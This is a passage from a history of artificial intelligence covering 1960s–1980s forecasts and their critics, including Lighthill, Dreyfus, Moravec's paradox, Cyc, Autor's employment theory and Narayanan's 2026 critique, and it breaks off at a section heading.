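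Lighthill found programs that worked, such as DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of chemical compounds from mass-spectrometer data. But DENDRAL worked because people had built a great deal of detailed chemistry into it. Chess programs had reached the standard of an English county club player, and he gave most of the credit to the people who had written the formula for judging positions. He concluded that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

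John McCarthy replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic normally means a device for reducing it. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop supports him, since it already discussed the inefficiency of exhaustive search, as *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) notes. But the founders overestimated how much heuristics would help. McCarthy conceded that some people had been "briefly over-optimistic" about general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems.

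McCarthy also thought Lighthill had misunderstood chess programs. He said they usually went wrong because they had never examined the right line of play, and less often because they had misjudged the position at the end of one. If so, the combinatorial explosion mattered even more in chess than Lighthill had allowed. McCarthy mentioned that he had bet £250 on better chess programs by 1978. He lost the bet that year, when the Scottish master David Levy beat one of the strongest programs in a match.

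### Shakey and SHRDLU

Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute built Shakey, the robot in the *Life* article, between 1966 and 1972. It had wheels, a television camera, a range finder and bump sensors, and a large computer controlled it by radio. When someone typed an instruction to push a block off a platform, Shakey could find a ramp, push it against the platform, roll up and push the block off.

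A planning program called STRIPS worked out that sequence itself, using rules that gave each action's preconditions and effects. To roll up a ramp, for example, Shakey had to be at the foot of it and the ramp had to be against the platform; afterwards, Shakey would be on the platform. STRIPS started with the goal and looked for an action that would achieve it. Then it looked for actions that would satisfy that action's preconditions, and continued until it reached something the robot could do straight away.

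The method depended on the rooms being simple. They had flat floors and held a few large, plain blocks and wedges, whose edges the camera could pick out. Usually nothing moved unless Shakey moved it, so a plan that was right at the start stayed right. STRIPS also assumed that an action changed only what its rule listed. In a real kitchen, somebody might move a chair while the robot is planning a route around it, and a robot that pulls a tablecloth also moves the dishes on it. A programmer could add a rule about tablecloths, but there would always be another case, and every new rule would give the planner more combinations to search.

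Perception was hard even in plain surroundings. Lighthill reported that robots needed a discouraging amount of computer time to distinguish everyday objects of very different shapes, and that giving them the hand-eye coordination an octopus can learn had been formidably difficult. Some researchers therefore worked without a camera or arm and gave their programs the positions of the blocks.

He contrasted this record with an automatic landing system for aircraft, built by ordinary engineers, with a certified failure rate below one in ten million. McCarthy pointed out that the engineers were also working with a simplified world. Radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position, and somebody guaranteed that the runway was straight and clear. He wrote that landing on an unprepared dirt strip with cows and potholes would need AI, and that driving a car in uncontrolled surroundings would be harder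 still.

The most impressive program of the period, SHRDLU, did not control a robot. Terry Winograd wrote it at MIT for his doctoral thesis and held a typed conversation with it about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. According to Lighthill, it carried out commands to stack the blocks, queried commands that were impossible or ambiguous, and answered questions about what was on the table and what had been there earlier.

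SHRDLU could use the table to work out what a sentence meant. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can be an instruction to move a pyramid that is now on a block, or to put a pyramid on a block that is already in the box. The program could check which arrangement existed. This was an advance on programs that used only grammar, but it worked because SHRDLU had a complete and correct list of everything in its world. Nobody has such a list for an ordinary room, let alone for everything people talk about.

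Lighthill added a postscript about Winograd's thesis on the program SHRDLU because it had revived some researchers' hopes for the whole field. He admired the thesis, but noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been barely enough for a slow conversation about a table top. SHRDLU resolved ambiguities by proving theorems about the blocks, and he expected that method to fail in any much wider world because of the combinatorial explosion. Armstrong and colleagues add that names such as "red" and "block" in a program can make it seem to understand more than it does. SHRDLU could respond sensibly to "pick up a big red block", but it had no grasp of those ideas in any other setting.

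### The box in the pen

Translation was the first large test of whether computers could deal with language outside a simplified world. According to Dreyfus, five US government agencies spent about $16 million on it over roughly ten years. Researchers had quickly built a mechanical dictionary, which replaces each word with its equivalent, and this persuaded many of them that a working system was close.

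In 1966 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, known as ALPAC, reported on machine translation. It had readers rate sentences from human and machine translations of Russian scientific writing for intelligibility and for how much of the original's information they preserved, and the machine translations did worse. The committee also considered the cost of making machine output usable. When a Georgetown University project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct them, which made the job slightly slower and more expensive than ordinary translation. According to a standard AI textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the committee found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect", and the US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects.

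The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, had already shown in 1960 why it was so hard. In his example, a little boy called John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A translator into French has to choose between *stylo*, a pen for writing, and *parc*, a playpen. Grammar doesn't help, because both are nouns. Checking which words are nearby doesn't help either, because "the pen was in the box" contains the same words and probably refers to a writing pen.

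Readers take "pen" to mean a playpen without noticing the ambiguity, because they know that a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen but small enough to fit in a playpen. A programmer could give a computer these facts, but the next sentence might depend on knowing that people can't sign letters after they die, and the one after that on knowing that rain makes washing wet. Bar-Hillel thought it absurd to suppose that anyone could give a machine a universal encyclopaedia. Even if somebody did, the program would have to find the relevant fact among millions, and the combinatorial explosion would make that search very slow.

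### Dreyfus and the tree-climber

Dreyfus thought that difficulties like these had a common source. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation hired him as a consultant to evaluate its AI programme, which Newell and Simon led. He concluded that people avoid the combinatorial explosion because most of their thinking isn't a search through possibilities, and that they have abilities that programs following explicit rules lack.

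One of these was what Dreyfus called fringe consciousness, a background awareness that directs a person's attention. His evidence was a chess player's spoken thoughts, which Simon had quoted. The player started with "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook", and only then worked through particular moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a person considers far fewer than 100 positions before moving. Dreyfus argued that the player could not have found the rook by checking each piece and all its possible defenders, so he must have noticed it in some other way.

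People can also tell what is essential in a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon tried to give a program this ability by having it plan proofs in logic while ignoring small changes, such as swapping the order of two terms. But they had themselves decided which eight of the twelve permitted operations were essential, and Dreyfus objected that this was the part that required insight.

Dreyfus described another human ability, which he called ambiguity tolerance: being only as precise as the situation requires. A chess program, for example, needs a definition of "danger". Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and what a capture would expose, and some of those things depend on whether other pieces are in danger. Dreyfus argued that a program must either cut the definition short and play crudely or reason in a circle. A person settles the question just well enough to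 choose a move. Much of what he described is now called tacit knowledge, know-how that people use but cannot fully state as rules.

He sorted activities by how much they depend on such abilities. In his view, computers could handle rote association and simple formal problems, such as noughts and crosses. They would have limited success with chess, where the rules are exact but there are too many possibilities to list. Digital computers could not handle ordinary language, riddles or the recognition of varied or distorted patterns at all. He concluded that the boundary of what such machines could do "is near".

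Many researchers saw each working program as a step towards human intelligence. Dreyfus quoted two who defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", and replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. This mistake is now called the first-step fallacy. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 *Fortune* article that describes it as the belief that getting a simple system to work puts researchers on the way to a machine with practical intelligence.

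Someone climbing a tree to reach the moon gets closer with every branch, but the method stops working at the top. Sceptics of an AI method have difficulty knowing where its limit lies. The chess program that lost to a child in 1960 looked like a good example of a method that could never reach its goal, yet Deep Blue also searched ahead and scored positions, and it beat Kasparov on far faster hardware.

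### How the field replied, and who was right

Newell and Simon vigorously criticised Dreyfus's paper, according to Brey. Seymour Papert of MIT drafted a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, in which he accused Dreyfus of reviving an "old game of generating curious arguments". One chapter, headed "Liars?", is on whether Simon had hidden his difficulties. Muehlhauser found that AI researchers hardly responded to Dreyfus's arguments and, when they did, often misrepresented them in ways anyone could detect by checking the original.

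Dreyfus quoted a better objection from the computer scientist Paul Armer. Armer wrote that even if there is some limit machines can never pass, there was no evidence that they were close to it. Dreyfus answered that the recent difficulties suggested they were. Those difficulties were weak evidence, because a few years without progress might mean only that researchers had not yet found the right method.

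Dreyfus first looked wrong about chess. In 1965 he wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, which was a fair description of the programs he knew. Two years later he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program from MIT, and by 1972 Lighthill was comparing the best programs to experienced amateurs. Dreyfus's deeper mistake was to assume that a machine could not play well by counting out huge numbers of positions, because people don't play that way. He did foresee that a person who could call on a computer to calculate variations would be "a formidable opponent".

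Later historians disagree about him. Muehlhauser had gathered from some histories that Dreyfus was badly informed and that the field was right to ignore him, and from others that many of his criticisms were correct. After reading the paper he sided firmly with the second group, and judged Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct "for roughly the right reasons". Armstrong and colleagues also found him remarkably prescient, especially about ambiguity and context, but thought he had pushed his predictions to extremes. By the time they were writing, digital computers could beat anyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

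The two assessments differ most on what Dreyfus meant by a "digital computer". Muehlhauser takes him to mean one programmed with the rule-based methods of the time, and points out that other writers, including Shannon, also used the term loosely. Armstrong and colleagues see no reason to reinterpret the term, since Dreyfus wrote that researchers should think in the long run of "non-digital automata". That sentence fits their reading better, but most of his argument is about explicit rules, which fits Muehlhauser's. Either way, Dreyfus was wrong about the hardware. He considered ordinary language the most hopeless area, yet the language models that people mistook for humans in the tests of 2025 ran on digital computers. His criticism of rule-based methods has held up much better, because programmers did not build those models by writing down the rules of conversation.

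Although Dreyfus proved right, Armstrong and colleagues point out that it would have been reasonable in 1965 to trust the Dartmouth organisers instead. The organisers had built computers and worked on the theory behind them, while Dreyfus was an outsider who contradicted the experts. Armstrong and colleagues think the experts should have been less certain and watched whether the cycle of success, excitement and difficulty continued. They don't conclude that people should trust outsiders, who are usually wrong.

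### What the founders said afterwards

McCarthy, one of the field's founders, wrote in his reply to Lighthill that every so often somebody invents a general scheme that is supposed to solve any problem once a machine has the relevant knowledge. He said that belief in two such schemes, one of them Newell, Shaw and Simon's General Problem Solver, had led to published predictions that computers would reach certain levels of performance by certain times, but "regrettably they were mistaken". McCarthy still thought that one of these schemes would probably prove adequate eventually, and asked only that inventors express their hopes more cautiously.

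He also described a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which somebody gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining how the program works or which kinds of problem it can handle. If that was common, researchers lacked the information to judge whether a success would lead to further progress. McCarthy's own forecasts became so broad that they could hardly be wrong. In 1977 he gave a range of five to 500 years for human-level machines, and the next year he gave the same range for domestic robots.

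Patrick Winston of MIT also blamed money, recalling in the 1982 *Fortune* article that when funding was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". The need for funding might explain some of the public promises, but not why Simon and Newell made their predictions in 1957 to an audience of operations researchers, or why McCarthy bet his own money on chess.

Armstrong and colleagues offer the less cynical explanation that the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop expected to handle intelligence as they had handled other complicated problems, by making a simple model and improving it until it was useful. In this account, describing their models in human terms gave the organisers an illusion of understanding. The organisers also had little idea how much computing the job would take. The IBM 701, which one of them had designed, had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone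 who expected intelligence from such machines was assuming that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary.

Some scientists kept making bold forecasts after the early ones failed. In 1972 "able and respected" scientists, whom Lighthill does not name, wrote to him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Neither happened. Lighthill reported that the more common view among people who had studied the work was that it was unrealistic to expect highly general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge before the end of the century, and no such systems appeared by then.

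### The first AI winter

Historians disagree about when the first AI winter began and whether the whole field had one, as Muehlhauser's comparison of their accounts shows. Some date it to about 1973, when the Pentagon's research agency cut its spending on AI and Lighthill's report led the British government to end support at all but two universities. The textbook that quotes the ALPAC report puts the "dose of reality" earlier, from 1966 to 1973, and includes in it the end of US funding for machine translation and the collapse of funding for neural networks after 1969, when Minsky and Papert published a book proving that simple networks had severe limits.

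The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, by contrast, called the decade from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". He wrote that Lighthill's report had caused difficulties for basic research, but that the promise of useful applications had kept overall funding up. The computer designer Danny Hillis remembered that MIT's AI laboratory was in "explosive growth" when he arrived as a student in 1974. A few years later the problems looked harder, and methods that had worked in simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems.

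Separating the funding by country and subject resolves much of the disagreement. Britain did have an AI winter. An introduction to the online edition of Lighthill's report says the loss of confidence lasted almost a decade and the next major effort began in 1982. In the United States, machine translation and neural networks lost most of their funding, while spending on other kinds of AI seems to have recovered quickly or never fallen far.

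The cause of the cuts is also disputed. Lighthill and ALPAC both blamed poor results, but a law called the Mansfield Amendment had required the Pentagon's agency to favour research with a military purpose, regardless of what AI had achieved. Skinner connects the tighter budgets to the Vietnam War, after which people questioned defence spending in general. He considers the 1970s an immensely fruitful time for AI. The size of the cuts is therefore a poor guide to how badly the forecasts had failed. Muehlhauser found more agreement that, by the early to mid-1970s, most researchers had begun to realise how hard human-level machine intelligence would be and to guard against predicting it too soon.

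## 1961–1994: the argument that hard tasks are easy for machines and easy tasks hard

By the early 1970s chess programs played about as well as a good club player, but robots still needed a discouraging amount of computer time to tell one household object from another. Several researchers came to think this contrast was part of a general pattern, in which tasks that adults find hard, such as chess, are easy for computers, while the seeing and moving that a small child does without thinking are very hard. People now call this Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. If they were right, the founders of AI based their forecasts on the wrong tasks. But these researchers made different versions of the argument, and some of their claims have held up much better than others.

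### Where the argument came from

An early version of the argument contrasted thinking with perceiving. In *Pattern Recognition by Machine*, Selfridge (1960) described progress towards machines that could recognise letters. According to the article's summary, there was little doubt that computers could think, "but they still cannot perceive".

In 1961, Claude Shannon said that the computers of the time were good at arithmetic but bad at patterns. He asked whether anyone could design a computer that dealt naturally in "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities" instead of performing sequential operations on ten-digit numbers. He left open whether such a machine would have the same trouble.

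In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognize a friend's face among thousands without being able to explain how. Skills can be tacit too. In an earlier book, Polanyi gave the rule that keeps a bicycle upright: for a given angle of imbalance, the rider has to steer along a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and learning it wouldn't help a beginner. It might help a robot, though, because a computer can use the formula directly. Engineers may therefore be able to describe a skill even when the people who have it can't.

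Marvin Minsky's version of the argument, in *The Society of Mind* (1986), was that "in general, we're least aware of what our minds do best." He added that people notice simple mental processes that work badly more than complex ones that work perfectly. An adult doing long division notices every step and most mistakes, but can reach for a cup without noticing how they do it. Minsky's claim implies that researchers will underestimate how much a robot must do to reach for a cup, but not that a machine can't do it.

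At Stanford, Moravec programmed a wheeled cart to steer around obstacles using a television camera. In 1979 the cart crossed a room full of chairs on its own, but it took about five hours because it stopped after every metre or so to compute for ten minutes or more. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or in intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

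Moravec explained this by evolution. The parts of the human brain that handle the senses and movement contain, he wrote, a billion years of experience of how to survive in the world. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he called reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", effective only because the older knowledge supports it. Seeing and moving look easy because people are so good at them, while abstract thought seems harder than it is because people are so new to it. Moravec still expected machines to see once computers were powerful enough, and he calculated when that would be.

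Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, based a research programme on the argument. In the 1980s he decided to build robots with "No cognition. Just sensing and action." He later complained that early researchers had equated intelligence with "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and calculus, and had ignored a child's ability to tell a coffee cup from a chair.

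Brooks built each robot's behaviour in layers. The lowest layer connected the sensors to the motors so that the robot steered away from obstacles. A second layer made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. Each layer could override the ones below it, but no central program held a map of the room or planned a route. One of these robots went around MIT offices collecting empty drink cans. Brooks also argued from evolution that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once a creature can move about and react to its surroundings. It took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, and only about 450 million more to get from insects to people.

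Brooks's claim went further than Moravec's. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, summarise him as arguing that intelligence needs only perception and action, and that internal models of the world merely make it more practical. They disagree that intelligence needs a body. They argue that a machine's symbols need a consistent connection to something outside the machine, which could be a digital environment such as the internet. They concede that artificial intelligence will probably come first from machines with bodies, because a digital environment rich enough to replace the physical world would be hard to build. They also say that a machine can be intelligent without physical intuition, which may be true, but such a machine would not meet Simon's standard.

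The psychologist Steven Pinker made the broadest claim in *The Language Instinct* (1994), writing that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". He predicted that stock analysts, petrochemical engineers and parole board members were in danger of losing their jobs to machines, while gardeners, receptionists and cooks were safe for decades. Shannon had described this weakness in one kind of computer, but Pinker treated it as a general rule about machines.

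### The argument in steps

Taken together, these authors supply an argument with four steps:

1. To program a computer in the ordinary way, somebody has to state what it should do as explicit rules.
2. People can state the rules of arithmetic or chess, because they learned them as rules. They cannot state how they see a cup, grasp it, or pick out the words in a stream of speech.
3. Evolution has refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years and abstract reasoning only very recently, so seeing and moving depend on far more machinery in the brain.
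4. That machinery works without effort or awareness. People who judge a task by how hard it feels will therefore misjudge how hard it is to program.

The argument doesn't depend on evolution if its conclusion is only about hand-written programs. If nobody can state the rules for recognising a face, nobody can program them into a computer, however long ago the ability evolved. Evolution matters for the broader conclusion that such tasks are hard for any machine, because it suggests that the brain's method is very complicated. Even a machine that didn't need written rules would then have a lot to reproduce.

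Whether somebody can write down the rules for an ability seems to be a better guide to how hard it is to program than the ability's evolutionary age. Hand-written programs did badly at speech and translation as well as at vision. People understand speech without effort, but it is much younger than sight or movement, so it should have been comparatively easy to program if age were what mattered. Brooks did expect language to be simple once the older abilities were in place. Tacit knowledge explains these failures better than age does, since people can't state how they understand a sentence or recognise a face. Some very old abilities are also easy to copy. Animal hearts have kept a rhythm for hundreds of millions of years, and engineers in the 1950s built pacemakers that did the same with a simple timing circuit.

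### Choosing a chess move and making it

Suppose a robot with a camera and an arm is playing White. It has to choose a move and then pick up the piece.

The program needs very little information to choose the move. Half a byte can record which piece, if any, stands on a square, so 32 bytes cover all 64 squares, and a few more bits cover details such as the right to castle. The rules of chess determine which moves are legal. A simple program can compare them by adding up the pieces, counting a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9.

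Suppose White's knight can capture either an undefended pawn, worth 1 point, or a bishop, worth 3, that a black pawn defends. A program that looks only at its own move will take the bishop. A program that also looks at Black's reply will take the pawn and gain 1 point, because taking the bishop would lose the knight, which is also worth 3. A stronger program looks further ahead and evaluates positions more carefully, but a programmer can still write down and check every step. It is also certain that the move will put the knight on its new square and remove the pawn.

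To pick up the knight, the robot first has to find it. A modest camera image of 640 by 480 pixels, with one byte per pixel for each of three colours, takes up 921,600 bytes, nearly 29,000 times as much data as the chess position. Nothing in the image is marked "knight". Brightness alone can't reliably identify the white pieces either. On a scale from 0 to 255, a white knight in the shadow of the robot's arm might measure 90, while a black bishop under a lamp measures 140, so any cut-off that counts the knight as white will count the bishop as white too.

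The programmer could add a rule about shape, but a knight looks like a horse's head from the side and a narrow post from the front, and a rook may hide half of it from the robot's view. Each rule works for the pictures the programmer had in mind and fails for others. People looking at the same board just see a knight, so they can't tell the programmer which rule is missing.

The robot then has to work out where the knight is, choose two points on its carved surface, get its fingers there without knocking over the pieces on either side, and squeeze by the right amount. To lift an object of weight *W* between two upright surfaces, each finger must press with a force of at least *W*/(2*μ*), where *μ* measures the friction between finger and object. A 40-gram knight weighs about 0.4 newtons. If *μ* is 0.4, each finger has to press with half a newton, but if the varnish is slippery and *μ* is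 0.1, it has to press with two newtons. The camera image doesn't show how slippery the varnish is. A person feels the knight begin to slip and tightens their grip, usually without noticing. The robot needs sensors that detect slipping and a rule for responding to it. If it knocks the knight over, the board no longer matches the 32 bytes in its memory.

When Deep Blue played Kasparov in 1997, a member of the IBM team sat at the board, typed in Kasparov's moves and moved Deep Blue's pieces by hand, so the computer didn't have to see the board or handle the pieces.

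### What this explains about the early forecasts

The programs that encouraged the founders proved theorems, played draughts and picked shares. In each case a programmer had already done the perceiving, by turning the board or the company accounts into symbols. The founders treated success at these tasks as progress towards human ability in general. They assumed a single scale of intelligence, with toddlers at the bottom and mathematicians near the top, on which a program that proves theorems must already have passed the toddlers. The assumption was wrong because the program could not do most of what a toddler can.

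Some early forecasters recognized that tasks easy for people could be hard for machines, but still named dates that were too early. I. J. Good's argument about the lizard is close to what Moravec wrote 25 years later, yet Good allowed only 16 years for machines to match human ability. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in rough physical work, but still allowed only 20 years. The argument can be used to identify which tasks will take machines longest, but not to estimate how long they will take.

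The argument also can't explain why the forecasts about adult puzzles failed. Chess is the standard example of a task that is easy for computers, yet Simon and Newell's forecast for it was off by thirty years. The combinatorial explosion explains that mistake. Chess was "easy" only in that programmers could see what the computer had to do. Doing it well enough still took four decades of faster hardware and better programs.

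### Writing common sense down

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began writing a universal encyclopaedia for machines, an idea that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had dismissed as absurd. He called the project Cyc, from the middle of "encyclopaedia", and ran it at a research consortium that, according to Muehlhauser, the United States had formed in response to a Japanese plan to build intelligent computers. Lenat was less interested in what encyclopaedias contain than in what their authors assume every reader already knows, for example that dead people don't go shopping.

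His staff entered these facts by hand in a logical language. Given that every tree is a plant and that plants eventually die, Cyc could work out that trees eventually die. But Cyc also had a rule that people have no electrical parts. When it processed a story about a man called Fred shaving with an electric razor, it treated Fred and the razor as one object and asked whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving.

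Adding more facts to Cyc created conflicts between them. For example, vampires don't exist, but Dracula is a vampire. The team handled such conflicts by dividing Cyc's knowledge into contexts, such as fiction and the real world. This meant somebody had to decide where each statement applied as well as whether it was true.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules. By 2017 it held about 24.5 million rules and facts, nearly a hundred times as many, and had taken well over 1,000 person-years of work. Lenat had also expected that after about ten years Cyc would contain enough knowledge to learn the rest mainly by reading, but people were still entering knowledge by hand after that. The company that took over the project in the 1990s sold specialized systems, including one that helped medical researchers find suitable patients in hospital records, but Cyc never acquired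 the general common sense that Lenat had planned.

Cyc showed that people can make a good deal of tacit knowledge explicit. People rarely think about the fact that a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen, but anyone can say so when asked. Lenat's staff wrote down millions of such statements without completing the list. Skills are different from facts, because asking people more questions won't produce the rules for recognising a face. Lenat didn't try to write down how to see or grasp, so his project leaves Moravec's claim about perception and movement largely untested. It is good evidence that common-sense facts are too numerous and too dependent on context to enter by hand, but one project with one design can't prove that every attempt would fail.

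### Which jobs computers would take

In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used Polanyi's idea to explain how computers had affected employment. He argued that a computer can replace a worker only where somebody can write down the procedure the worker follows. That is often possible in bookkeeping, filing and repetitive factory work, which tend to pay middling wages. It is harder for managers and scientists, who tend to earn more and rely on judgement and creativity they can't fully explain, and for cleaners and care workers, who tend to earn less and rely on sight, speech and adapting to whatever they find. Autor's account therefore predicts that computers will remove jobs from the middle of the wage range while employment grows at both ends, as had happened in the United States and much of Europe.

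He did not expect the middle of the job market to keep shrinking indefinitely. Many of the remaining jobs there, such as medical technician or electrician, combine routine procedures with judgement and dealing with people, and he thought employers would find it hard to separate the two. He predicted that a substantial group of these jobs would survive in the coming decades.

Autor and Pinker agree that the cook's job is safe, but they disagree about the stock analyst's. Pinker assumed that the analyst's reasoning was a hard problem of the kind that is easy for machines. In Autor's theory, the analyst is one of the people whose judgement nobody can write down. In the twenty years between their publications, computers took over much clerical work while banks kept hiring analysts. Autor's theory fits that period better, though he wrote at the end of it and had the benefit of hindsight.

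Autor also described two ways around the problem. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until explicit rules are enough. In Amazon's warehouses, for example, robots carried whole shelves across a floor marked out for them, and people took the goods off the shelves. Engineers can also use machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from examples. Autor was cautious about how soon that would work for most jobs, but his prediction depends on it, because if a program can learn a judgement from examples, nobody needs to be able to explain that judgement to automate it.

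### Objections and replies

Allen Newell rejected the argument in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), before Moravec had published *Mind Children*. He called it a "myth" that higher reasoning is relatively easy to automate and that the abilities people share with animals are very difficult to automate. He traced the myth to a split among researchers between about 1955 and 1965, when each group chose tasks that suited its methods. Those who worked with symbols chose problems such as games and theorems, while those who worked with continuous quantities, often in networks that learned, chose the recognition of letters, speech and images. The symbolic group kept the name "artificial intelligence", and by 1971 its main international conference had decided to stop accepting papers purely on pattern recognition.

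Newell warned readers that he was a partisan in some of this history, and he explained where the belief came from without showing that it was false. His account does suggest that how hard a task looks depends on the researcher's tools. People who worked with symbols would naturally find chess manageable and vision baffling. That can't be the whole explanation, since researchers who specialised in recognition weren't making quick progress either.

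The fullest recent attack is AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay of January 2026 by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (not the Narayanan who wrote with Ma). He points out that nobody has ever tested the claim. To do so, a researcher would have to take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for machines, and see whether the two are related. He thinks people see a pattern because they consider only the tasks that AI researchers find interesting. His examples fall into four groups:

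| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; noughts and crosses | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs; reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve thousands of tasks that are easy for both people and machines, and these draw little notice. Serious researchers mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, because they expect to get nowhere. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, which fits the paradox.

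A made-up example shows how strong this selection effect could be. If 100 tasks were split evenly into four groups, by whether they are easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, there would be no relationship between the two kinds of difficulty. Suppose researchers discussed all 50 tasks that fit the paradox, but only 5 of the 25 in each of the other two groups. The paradox would then appear to hold for 50 of the 60 tasks they discussed, or 83%, compared with 50% of the full set.

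Moravec has a partial defence. He compared particular abilities, and his comparison was accurate in 1988 whatever the pattern across all possible tasks. Some of Narayanan's tasks, such as reading scripts that nobody can read, also don't matter to a forecast of human-level machine intelligence, because people can't do them either. The founders overlooked tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, and a long list of things that are easy for both would not have helped them. These points don't defend Pinker's slogan, because plenty of work that people can do with difficulty, such as arguing a case in court or running a company, was also hard for the machines of 1994. Anyone who applied the slogan to that work would have expected machines to be doing it soon.

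Narayanan also objects that reasoning has been easy for computers only in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete. Moravec admired planning programs such as STRIPS, but Narayanan thinks they look quaint now because they broke down whenever real situations departed from their rules. Reasoning in an open domain takes common sense, which believers in the paradox count as hard for machines, so they can't also say that reasoning is easy. Narayanan suggests that feedback may be part of the difference between closed and open domains. A program can play millions of games of chess and get the result of each one immediately, but nobody can quickly and accurately grade millions of legal arguments. In January 2026 he regarded reasoning that could replace human experts in law or scientific research as an unsolved problem.

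Hubert Dreyfus had made much the same distinction in a letter to The New York Review of Books. He said programs succeeded when the relevant data came down to "a few clearly specifiable alternatives" and failed when they did not. In draughts, for instance, the colour and position of a piece matter, but its size and temperature never do.

Physical tasks also divide into closed and open ones. In 1982 the company Novag sold a chess computer with a mechanical arm that moved its own pieces. It didn't need to see, because the board and pieces were standard and each square had a known position. Factory robots were welding car bodies by the 1970s, since every car arrived at the same spot. Clearing a stranger's kitchen table is an open task, and so is translating a novel. For hand-written programs, whether a task is closed or open predicts success better than whether it involves thinking or moving.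 This also fits the step about explicit rules, because somebody can list everything that matters in a closed task. A reader commented under the essay that people invented formal systems like chess by leaving out the mess of the real world, and then built computers to run formal systems, so the two were bound to suit each other.

Narayanan also finds the evolutionary story "highly dubious". Reasoning may be recent, but it builds on abilities that animal brains have acquired over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could acquire without them. Moravec himself wrote that reasoning depends on older knowledge. If so, its short history doesn't show that it is simple. The cases of speech and the pacemaker also count against the evolutionary story.

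A more modest version avoids these problems. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that people are specialists in what their ancestors needed to survive, so the abilities that come naturally are the ones that were most critical, which needn't be the simplest. People seem good at chess only compared with one another. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best player in history, loses to programs that are no longer particularly hard to write. This account doesn't require an estimate of how complicated each part of the brain is. It supports only the conclusion that human effort is a poor measure of how hard a task is, which is close to what Minsky said in 1986. But Goldfeder and colleagues also present Moravec's paradox as an established observation without citing any systematic test, a habit Narayanan complains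 about.

Narayanan's strongest evidence against the general claim is computer vision. For decades people cited it as an example of the paradox, until deep learning greatly improved object recognition around 2012 and 2013. Researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out, and were mainly waiting for suitable hardware. Anyone who relied on the paradox in 2010 would have expected vision to stay hard. Narayanan thinks people who now take comfort in the difficulty of robotics are making the same mistake, because a breakthrough could come at any time.

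The success of deep learning is consistent with the claim about hand-written programs, because the networks learned to recognise a cup from labelled pictures and nobody worked out the rules and programmed them. Thirty years of trouble with vision, speech and translation support the view that people can't program what they can't put into words, but not the view that such tasks are hard for every kind of machine. Shannon was careful not to make that broader claim in 1961.

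Picking up a chess piece could still be difficult for machines because training needs examples. People have put billions of pictures and pages of text online, but very few recordings of what fingers feel when a piece begins to slip. This explanation has little to do with evolution or explicit rules.

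## 1981–2012: narrower promises, then forecasts based on computing power

In the early 1980s companies began to make money from AI, mostly with programs that nobody expected to match a person. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules for one narrow task. The first commercial success was R1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure orders for its computers. For example, a rule might add a cable if an order included a disk drive but no cable to connect it. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, R1 was saving the company about $40 million a year by 1986. The chemicals company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and was developing 500 more. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

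R1's task was self-contained, so it needed no common sense. *Fortune* reported in 1984 that Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, a Yale researcher, thought programs like R1 relied largely on twenty-year-old programming techniques that had become practical because computers were cheaper.

Japan's government promised more in 1981, when it announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that would reason using logic on many processors at once and communicate with people in ordinary language. The United States responded with the research consortium that housed Cyc, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report. Japanese engineers built prototype parallel computers, but Wikipedia's *AI winter* lists the "quiet disappearance" of the project's original goals among the setbacks of the 1990s.

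### The 1984 warning

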